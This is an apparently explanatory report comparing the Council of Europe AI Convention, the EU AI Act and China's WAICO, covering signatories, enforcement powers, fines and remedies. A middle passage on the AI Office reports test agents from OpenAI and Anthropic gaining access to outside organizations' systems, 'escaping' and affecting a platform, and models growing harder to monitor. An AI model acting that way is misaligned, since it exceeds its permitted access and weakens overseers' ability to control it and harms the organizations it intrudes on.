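| Council of Europe members outside the EU | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Turkey |
| Other states that took part in the negotiations | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |
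| European Union | The EU itself, which ratified on 15 May 2026 | The 27 member states, which take part through the EU |

Support for the treaty is strongest in the EU's neighbourhood. All nine candidates for EU membership except Serbia and Turkey have signed. A candidate gives up little by signing, because it will have to apply the AI Act anyway if it joins. Support is weaker outside Europe. Fewer than half of the eleven negotiating states that are not Council of Europe members have signed, and Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory.

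Ukraine signed the Convention but declared that it will not apply in the areas Russia occupies until Ukraine regains control of them.

### Four ratifications short

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, so four more must follow the EU's, at least three of them from member states. Ratification by Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom would bring the total to five but would not be enough, because only Norway and the United Kingdom are member states. If Switzerland ratified instead of Japan, the last of the four ratifications would start the three-month wait before the treaty enters into force.

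The threshold is also harder to meet because the EU's governments decided that the EU would join alone, so 27 of the 46 Council of Europe members will not ratify. The three member-state ratifications must come from the other 19, none of which had ratified by 23 October.

The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same ratification threshold and waiting period as the AI Convention. It took about two years and seven months from opening to entry into force, and its first five ratifications came from Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. Four of those countries are now in the EU, so they cannot help bring the AI Convention into force in the same way. To match that pace, the AI Convention would need its remaining four ratifications by about the end of December 2026, which would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

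The Convention was not yet in force on 23 October 2026, when Overheid.nl listed no entry-into-force date for any signatory. Even if four states had ratified it the next day, it could not have bound anyone before 1 February 2027. Some websites wrongly state that it took effect in November 2025, but the first ratification, by the EU, came six months after that.

### WAICO's 29, 37 and 38

Reported totals for WAICO vary by date. Twenty-nine countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Dominica signed on 30 July and seven others the next day, bringing the total to 37. By 9 November, Xinhua reported, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was referring to 38 founding members.

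The fullest list of names is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for Europe's standards bodies.

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (15) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
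| Africa (13) | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe, including Russia (4) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that Reuters counted 12 Asian and 10 African signatories. The July list matches those numbers if Russia, which SESEC counts as Asian, is counted as European.

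Guo did not name the 38th country, and its identity is unclear. It presumably signed between August and early November. China has evidently kept the title of founding member open to later signatories, since its foreign ministry first gave that title to the countries that signed on 16 July.

No country is a member of the World AI Cooperation Organization yet, because its agreement has not entered into force. China was the first to ratify, by a vote of its legislature on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement*, 2026), and Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so once China and Russia have both formally notified their consent, only one more country needs to do so.

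WAICO could therefore come into legal existence well before the Convention, although its agreement opened for signature almost two years later. This reflects the two thresholds more than countries' enthusiasm, though the Convention would still be two ratifications short if it also needed only three of any kind.

SESEC reports an estimate by a Chinese science exchange centre that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. That looks generous, since their share of the world's population is closer to 40% on UN figures. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the 37 countries' combined population.

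WAICO's membership rules are more open than the Convention's. SESEC reports that any state may join, and that WAICO's Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization. The Council of Europe could in principle request observer status.

### Georgia, Serbia and the missing overlap

Georgia is the only country to have signed both the Convention and the WAICO agreement. It signed the Convention on the opening day but had not ratified it by late October. Its ambassador to China, Paata Kalandadze, signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026. Georgia has been an EU candidate since December 2023, but its accession process stalled the following year, and its government has been moving away from the EU.

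Serbia, a Council of Europe member and EU candidate, signed the WAICO agreement on the first day but has not signed the Convention. It could still sign later, but if it joined the EU first, it would take part through the EU instead.

The list of 20 states and the list of 37 share only one signatory, but this is much weaker evidence of two rival camps than it looks, because only two of the 37 countries, Georgia and Serbia, were eligible to sign the Convention. Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia could not sign because they had not taken part in the negotiations and the treaty is not yet open to them. Belarus has never belonged to the Council of Europe, and Russia lost its seat in March 2022 after invading Ukraine. Russia's exclusion also ended its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights six months later (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on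 Human Rights*, 2022).

WAICO is open to every country, so it is fairer to look at how many of the states that could sign the Convention have joined WAICO. Of those 57 states, only Georgia and Serbia have. But most of the other 55 are rich countries that do not need training places, so their staying out does not show that they regard WAICO as a rival.

Membership of a third body is a better guide to whether governments mix their commitments. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart, aimed at developing countries, to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments that now works through the OECD. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to that partnership and also signed in Shanghai. Kazakhstan similarly belongs to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica group. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution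 in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua.

### Why no EU country has signed for itself

France and Germany have not signed the Convention themselves because the EU's governments decided that the treaty falls under the EU's exclusive powers. Agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states, so the Convention will apply to both countries without their signatures.

The treaty would therefore cover more countries than have signed it. If every signatory ratified, it would bind 20 states directly and 27 more through the EU, or 47 in all. That is more than WAICO's 38, although the treaty and WAICO involve different commitments.

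No EU member state is among the 37 countries known to have signed the WAICO agreement.

### The United States after its signature

The United States signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, under President Joe Biden. It has not ratified, and Overheid.nl showed no renunciation by October 2026, so the signature still stands, though in practice it commits the country to very little.

Delay alone does not prove that the United States has rejected the treaty, because it also took five years to ratify the cybercrime convention, which it signed in 2001. The constitution requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate to approve a treaty. The Trump administration's policy is stronger evidence. At the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to Reuters reporting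 summarised by TNW. An administration with this view has little reason to ask the Senate to approve a treaty on managing AI's risks to human rights.

The United States has also stayed out of WAICO, and it drafted a letter warning partner governments against joining everything at once. It has the largest AI companies but is, in practice, outside both WAICO and the Council of Europe convention. The AI Act still covers those companies when they sell in Europe.

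American reluctance matters less to the Convention's ratification count than it might seem. An American ratification, like the EU's, would count towards the five needed for entry into force but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states.

### India, Japan, the Gulf states and other absentees

Governments rarely explain why they have not signed something, so the reasons for these absences are mostly inference.

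Japan took part in the Convention's negotiations, signed it in February 2025 and has not joined WAICO. Analysts cited by TNW describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the AI Act and the G7's work on AI. Japan, by contrast, is a developed country and launched the G7's main AI initiative, the Hiroshima process, during its 2023 presidency of the group.

India could not sign the Convention because it had not taken part in the talks, but it could have joined WAICO. Its absence from WAICO stands out because every other member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group that includes China, Russia and Pakistan, is on SESEC's list. India is sometimes willing to join Chinese-led institutions, and it is the second-largest shareholder in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. But it has refused to join the Belt and Road Initiative,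 partly because one of the main routes runs through the part of Kashmir that Pakistan controls. India also wants to speak for the Global South itself, and it hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Joining an organization that China proposed and hosts, with Pakistan as a fellow founder, would fit poorly with that ambition.

Oman signed in Shanghai on the first day, but the other five Gulf states, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, did not. None of the six could have signed the Convention, and neither could India. American technology probably explains part of the split. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are building large data centres around American chips, which they can import only with licences from Washington, and both the Emirates and Qatar have joined Pax Silica. Oman has much less at stake. If chips are the main reason, the Gulf absences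 support the rivalry reading, though the rival is the United States, not the EU or the Council of Europe.

Southeast Asia is divided too, but more of it has joined. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the regional bloc, have signed the WAICO agreement, and the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste have not. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been making inroads in the region by helping countries build their AI capacity. Singapore has strong AI programmes and needs that help less.

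Need alone does not explain which countries have joined. WAICO mainly offers help to countries that lack computing power and trained staff, yet 41 of Africa's 54 UN members, including Nigeria and Egypt, are missing from SESEC's list. Some may just be taking longer to decide. Togo and Tanzania signed two weeks after the ceremony, and WAICO has no budget, staff or first programme for a cautious finance ministry to assess.

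## What each can do when a rule is broken

An EU authority can fine a company that breaks the AI Act or order its product off the market. The Convention provides no penalties. Once it is in force, governments will report to one another on how they apply it, and people with complaints will rely on their own country's authorities and courts. The official summaries of the WAICO agreement mention no sanctions against members.

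### National authorities under the AI Act

Every EU country must have market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. They have long checked toys and electrical goods, and the AI Act extends the system to software. Under the amended law, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, financial supervisors check the high-risk systems that banks use. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar guarantees of independence, check the high-risk systems used in policing, migration control and the courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

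Under the EU AI Act, an authority can demand the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system. It can see the source code only if the documents and tests have not settled whether the system complies and it needs the code to decide. When it finds a breach, it gives the company at most 15 working days to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. If the company does too little, the authority can ban the system from the national market.

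One country's ban can then extend to the rest of the EU. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and if nobody objects within three months, they must all restrict the system. If somebody does object, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the ban is justified. A system that Finland banned in March could therefore still be on sale in Portugal in September. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the periods are 30 and 60 days.

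Authorities can also overrule a provider that has decided its own system is not high-risk, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. They can act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement if it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

Many of these powers will be of little use until December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin. For now, national authorities can mainly enforce the bans and the transparency duties.

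The AI Omnibus moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The office alone now supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure, and those that build AI into the largest online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a Portuguese firm that builds a legal assistant on an OpenAI model answers to a Portuguese authority. If a company it supervises doesn't cooperate, the office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

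### The AI Office and general-purpose models

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. The duties began in August 2025, but the powers to enforce them started a year later, on 2 August 2026. They cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office can use four powers of increasing severity:

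1. It can request documents and information, which the provider must supply.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. It may do this if the documents do not show whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks.
3. It can tell the provider to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
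4. It can fine the provider.

The Act calls the third power a "request" too, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. Before making a request, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during these talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Both sides have a reason to settle, because the company avoids a finding against it and the office avoids years in court.

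A case can start when the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, alerts it to a dangerous model, or when a firm that builds products on a model uses its right to complain about the developer. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers at AI companies and for users.

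### How large the fines can be

| Breach | Highest fine | Exception for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Small and medium-sized firms: whichever is lower |
| Most other duties on AI systems, including high-risk and transparency duties | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | Small, medium-sized and slightly larger ("small mid-cap") firms: whichever is lower |
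| Wrong or misleading information to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | The same firms: whichever is lower |
| Breach by the provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | None |

The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

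Below that point, the ceiling is the same for a company of any size. A start-up that develops a general-purpose model and has a turnover of €20 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million, three-quarters of a year's sales. If it sold hiring software instead, the ceiling would be 3% of turnover, or €600,000. Legislators presumably assumed that any company that can afford to train such a model is not really small, but that assumption weakens as training gets cheaper.

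In practice, fines should usually be well below these ceilings. The Commission may fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, must keep the fine proportionate, and must let the company respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office wrote the requests on the assumption that developers had used that time to work out whether their models pose systemic risk, prepare their documentation and either sign the Code of Practice or comply another way.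 It sent additional questions to developers of models with systemic risk.

The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Most requests went to firms that had not yet been in informal contact with the EU's AI Office, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

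The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but the Act's article on general-purpose models does not let companies refuse to answer, and the Commission can fine a provider for failing to do so. Under the Act's rules on AI systems, a company may decline a "simple request", though any answer it gives must be correct.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had gained access to outside organizations' systems. Both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, and an official said at the time that the Commission might follow up more formally, Euronews reported. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI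 must remain under human direction’*.

The Commission has since asked for more information, according to a November report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the two companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission's language has been tougher than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that it had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. On 7 September it had confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another incident, involving a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay,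 but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The incidents that led to the October requests happened during testing. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, so the companies may have broken no rule. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as if somebody had put it into service.

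The Act's definitions support Scannell's view. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU as part of its business, and puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose. A test agent that escapes seems to meet neither definition, because the company did not intend to release it.

A Commission official, whom Euronews did not name, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform with EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

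The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but does not show that the Act grants it. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, which is different from an unplanned effect on the market. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase means planned trials, such as a hospital trying a diagnostic tool on its own patients.

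Two other arguments look more promising. First, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A company that already sells such models in the EU might therefore be in breach if it tests carelessly, though it could reply that the duty covers only the models it sells. Second, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the OpenAI models involved as the company's flagship. If that model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for testing before release would not obviously apply to it.

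Even if the Commission wins this argument, the dates could prevent a fine. Both companies had disclosed the incidents by the end of July, but the power to fine model providers began on 2 August, and EU law does not allow a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place. The Commission could more safely fine a company for a misleading answer to its requests, or for poor security that continued into August.

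If Scannell is right, the gap is serious, because a company may test its most capable models for months before release, and the Act would place no duties on it for those models during that time. The European Commission notes that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the experts told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported.

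### A small staff and no decision yet

The AI Office has few evaluators. Shortly before the enforcement powers began, Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. On 31 July McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice. With 36 evaluators, the office would have had about one for each company that received a request in August.

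The office has some help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen. The office can also appoint outside experts. The legislators asked the Commission in a recital of the AI Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026) to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but did not set a number.

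By early December the office had announced no finding of a breach, no fine and no order to restrict or recall a model. Four months is not long for a regulator that must give companies a hearing, and large EU competition cases often take years. But in an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy organizations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act, including fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check claims about computing power and test results. Without enough evaluators, the office would have to accept many of these claims on trust.

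### Reports and peer pressure under the Convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is not yet in force, so no government can break it. Once it is, its main tool will be reports from the parties. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and deals with the risks from private companies. If the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the first reports would be due by 1 April 2029.

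The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, where representatives of the governments and the EU meet. The Conference can discuss problems, examine the declarations on private companies, recommend how to interpret the treaty and hold public hearings. It cannot fine a party or order it to change a law, and individuals have no right to complain to it.

Peer pressure works best when someone independent supplies the facts. The Council of Europe's convention on violence against women has a group of independent experts, GREVIO, that visits countries and publishes its findings, but the AI treaty creates no such group. Its Conference may only propose ways of bringing in expertise, so its first discussions could rest largely on what governments choose to report about themselves.

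Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose. They could agree to go to a court or an arbitrator, but neither can force the other to. A government that dislikes the criticism can also leave, and its obligations end three to four months after it gives notice. A party expelled from the Council of Europe for serious violations of human rights may have its role in the Conference restricted, but it would remain bound by the treaty.

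Enforcement with real consequences would have to come from within each country. Article 26 of the Council of Europe convention requires every party to have at least one independent and impartial body that oversees compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs, but does not specify those powers. One government might let its data protection authority fine public bodies and stop their systems, while another might have an ombudsman write recommendations. Both could claim to comply, though the second would have a harder time showing that recommendations alone are enough.

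### What the European Court of Human Rights can add

The Strasbourg court cannot enforce the AI treaty, because it applies the European Convention on Human Rights. But its judgments bind governments, and all 46 Council of Europe member states are under its authority. A person must first use the courts at home, then apply within four months of the final decision. If the court finds a violation of the Convention, it can award compensation, and the other governments check whether the state carries out the judgment.

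The court has already ruled on AI without a special treaty. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police had used facial recognition to identify and find a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The court held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. Russia had by then left the Council of Europe and no longer carries out the court's judgments, so the ruling had little practical effect.

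The European Court of Human Rights hears cases only against states, so someone whom a bank's software treated unfairly could not sue the bank there and would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her. The court also has no power over countries outside the Council of Europe that join the AI treaty, such as Canada or Japan if they ratify. No one can bring a case there against the EU either, because it has not yet joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

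### What is missing from WAICO

WAICO has published few rules that anyone could break, so it has little to enforce. The aims RCC lists, such as wider access to AI, are so broad that nobody could prove a government had failed to meet them. The published descriptions mention no inspections, complaints procedure, reports by members or means of settling disputes.

The WAICO agreement may include sanctions that the summaries leave out. Founding treaties often include penalties for members that do not pay their contributions. Under the UN Charter, for instance, a country that owes two full years of contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. A similar clause in the WAICO agreement would help fund the organization, but it would not protect people from badly designed AI systems.

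WAICO's most practical way to put pressure on a member would be to withhold help such as training places or computing access. A poor country might care more about losing that help than about criticism at a conference. Nothing indicates that WAICO plans to do this, and cutting off a government for misusing AI would be hard to reconcile with China's assurance that members will face no unnecessary constraints.

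### One welfare claim in three countries

Suppose a public agency uses AI to score benefit claims for likely fraud. The system gives one woman's claim a high score, and the agency refuses it. Her options depend mostly on where she lives.

**The Netherlands.** At present her best route is to object to the agency and then appeal to an administrative court, which can overturn the refusal. This route doesn't depend on the AI Act. EU data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself count as such a decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. If she thinks the agency broke these rules, she can complain to the Dutch data protection authority.

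Organizations can also bring cases. In 2020, after campaign groups and a trade union sued, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to flag possible benefit fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

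Under the AI Act, anyone, including a charity, can also complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but it need not decide her case and cannot pay her benefit. It also has little to enforce, because the duties on high-risk systems, including those used to decide on benefits, have not yet taken effect. The ban on social scoring could help if the agency had marked her down for unrelated behaviour, such as unpaid parking fines. The authority could then order the agency to stop. Whether it could also fine the agency depends on Dutch law, because the Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

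Her right to an explanation is less clear. Article 86, which has applied since August 2026, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to learn what part the system played and the main reasons for the decision. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The agency could argue that she has no right to an explanation under the Act until then, though she might still get one under data protection law.

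From 2 December 2027 a new system would have to meet all the duties. The agency would need to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is already consulting on a template for the assessment. The authority could examine the training data and order corrections. The public equality body could ask for the documents and, if they were not enough, for a technical test. She would still need the agency or a court to reverse the refusal, but she would have much better evidence.

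If the system was already in use before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since, these duties would not apply until August 2030, the deadline for older systems for public authorities. A woman refused a benefit in January 2028 might therefore have no more protection under the Act than she has today.

Georgia already uses a formula to score households that apply for its main poverty benefit. Neither the AI Act's definition of AI nor the Convention's would normally cover a fixed formula written by officials, so suppose the agency has replaced it with a system that learns from past cases. The woman can challenge the refusal with the agency and in Georgian courts. She can also ask the Public Defender, Georgia's ombudsman, to look into it, though the ombudsman mainly makes recommendations. If the courts reject her claim, she can apply to the European Court of Human Rights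 in Strasbourg, where she might argue that the state violated her privacy or denied her a fair hearing. She could win compensation, but probably only after several years.

Georgia has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so the treaty does not help her yet. Nothing will change automatically in Georgia in December 2027. If the government ratified the treaty and it were in force, the agency would have to keep records and give her enough information to contest the decision, and an independent Georgian body would have to oversee it. She could complain to the competent Georgian authority. The Conference of the Parties would not hear her case, but it might ask Georgia about the system when it discussed the country's first report, up to two years later. Georgia has also signed the WAICO agreement, but that gives her nobody else to complain to.

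Indonesia has signed the WAICO agreement, but her case there would also depend on national law. She could challenge the refusal in an administrative court or complain to the national ombudsman. Indonesia's 2022 data protection law also lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or other significant effects on them. If an official had signed off on the refusal, the agency could argue that this right did not apply.

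She could not take her case to an international court, because Southeast Asia has no human rights court. Indonesia has also not accepted the UN procedure for individual complaints about civil and political rights. The AI Act would not help even if a Dutch company had supplied the software, because the agency would be using it and its results outside the EU. Going by the published descriptions, WAICO would not give her a way to complain either, before or after December 2027. It might have trained the officials who run the system, which could make a wrongful refusal less likely.

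The result would differ in Brazil, which also signed the WAICO agreement. Brazil accepts the authority of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, so if the Brazilian courts rejected her claim, she could then take it to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can refer cases to that court.

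## Where the rules conflict or duplicate one another

From December 2027, a Dutch benefits agency that buys new software to score claims will have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules. If the Convention is in force by then, the EU will also be obliged to other governments to provide safeguards for the same claimants. This overlap is harmless if one set of safeguards satisfies both texts. A gap is worse because it leaves the claimant unprotected. A true conflict arises when obeying one rule means breaking another. Governments currently face plenty of overlap and several gaps. True conflicts between their obligations are hard to find, but companies are closer to facing one.

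### One system under two European texts

The AI Act will require the maker of hiring software to manage its risks, document it and design it for human oversight. The Convention has similar provisions in Articles 16, 14 and 8. The maker does not have to do the work twice, because the treaty places its duties on governments, and an EU law that makes companies keep records counts as the EU carrying out the treaty.

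The EU AI Act is stricter than the Council of Europe convention, but that does not put them in conflict. Article 22 of the convention lets parties give people more protection than it requires, and Article 21 prevents anyone from using the convention to reduce rights people already have.

Where the AI treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) overlaps with EU law, Article 27 requires parties that belong to the EU to apply EU rules "in their mutual relations". Lawyers call this a disconnection clause, and the Council of Europe's 2005 convention on human trafficking has a very similar one. If France and Germany had both joined the AI treaty, a dispute between them over hiring software would fall under the AI Act. EU members must still respect the treaty's object and purpose among themselves, and they must apply the treaty in full to other parties, so Switzerland could still hold them to it.

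Because the EU decided to join alone, member states such as France and Germany will not be parties in their own right, so the main sentence of this clause, read literally, currently applies to nobody. A second sentence extends the same treatment to other parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". It could cover Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway once the AI Act applies to them.

Inside the EU, the treaty will rank above the AI Act, and judges will have to interpret the Act in line with it where they can. Individuals would find it harder to rely on the treaty directly, because EU courts allow this only when a provision is clear, precise and needs no further legislation. Most of the treaty's articles require each party to "adopt or maintain measures".

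The EU's declaration on private companies, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, covers firms "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It does not mention development, although the convention covers a system from its design onwards. A company in Munich that builds crowd-surveillance software only for export would normally fall outside the AI Act and, it seems, the declaration too. Amnesty International and other groups wanted the Act to ban exports of prohibited technology, but legislators did not include a ban.

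The Act also relies on a list of high-risk uses, while the treaty covers any system that could interfere with human rights. Software that predicts which streets will see burglaries, without assessing individuals, does not appear to be on the Act's list. If it led police to concentrate patrols on one minority neighbourhood, the treaty's articles on equality and risk would apply, but the EU would have to carry them out by means other than the AI Act.

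### The months between the treaty and the Act's duties

The EU committed to implementing the treaty through the AI Act, then postponed the part of the Act that matches the treaty most closely. The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026, six months after the Commission proposed the delay and a month before the European Parliament voted for it, so the EU almost certainly foresaw the mismatch.

The length of the gap depends on when four more signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratify the treaty. If the last of them ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

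| Systems in the EU | When the high-risk duties begin | Gap if the treaty takes effect on 1 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 | 8 months |
| New systems in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 16 months |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 3 years and 4 months |
| Older systems sold to private users | Only if the design changes significantly | No fixed end |

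The gap for new stand-alone systems disappears if the final ratification comes after 31 August 2027. A ratification on that date would bring the treaty into force on 1 December, one day before the duties start. If the ratification came a day later, the treaty would take effect on 1 January 2028. The gaps in the other three rows would remain.

Other EU law fills part of the gap. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before an organization processes personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, and it restricts decisions made solely by machines. Discrimination law covers hiring decisions made by software as well as those made by managers. A 2024 directive, which governments had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires human oversight of the algorithms that manage delivery riders and other platform workers. But none of these laws puts a general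 duty on the maker of hiring software to test its accuracy and tell employers about its known weaknesses. An employer may therefore do a careful data protection assessment without the figures it most needs.

If accused of breaking the treaty during these months, the EU could reply that the treaty lets parties adapt their measures to the severity and probability of harm, and that the EU's declaration also mentions other EU laws. This reply is probably adequate for public bodies, since most of the systems that endanger individuals use personal data. It is weaker for companies, because the declaration names the AI Act as the main means of applying the treaty to them, and the most relevant part of the Act would not yet apply.

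Even a clear breach would have few consequences. Norway, for example, could raise it at the Conference of the Parties, but no court could order the EU to bring the duties forward. The EU's first report would be due by 1 April 2029, when the duties on new stand-alone systems would have applied for 16 months. The EU could also amend its declaration at any time under the treaty, though it would be embarrassing to change a promise because it had postponed its own law.

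### Security, defence and research

Both European texts exempt much of what governments do for security, though on different terms. The official summaries of WAICO's agreement contain no equivalent exemptions because they contain no duties on AI users that would require them. The nearest Chinese text is the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which is not binding and not part of the agreement.

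| Activity | AI Act | The Convention | China's 2023 initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Excludes systems used exclusively for this purpose, whoever operates them | Lets parties leave out activities related to it, on condition that they respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions | Urges states to prevent misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals |
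| Defence | Excludes systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes | Excludes all matters relating to national defence | Urges states, above all major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI |
| Research | Excludes systems made solely for scientific research, and work before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions | Excludes work on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No specific rule |

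The most important difference is that the Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for national security, while the treaty lets governments exempt activities "related to" it. Suppose a company sells a facial recognition camera network that the police will use to find thieves and the intelligence service will use to follow suspected spies. The company must comply with the Act because the network also has an ordinary policing use. Under the treaty, a government could exempt the intelligence service's use, and perhaps more, by arguing that the work relates to national security.

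The Council of Europe convention lets parties exempt national security activities, but those activities must still comply with the party's human rights obligations. The AI Act sets no such condition for secret services, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

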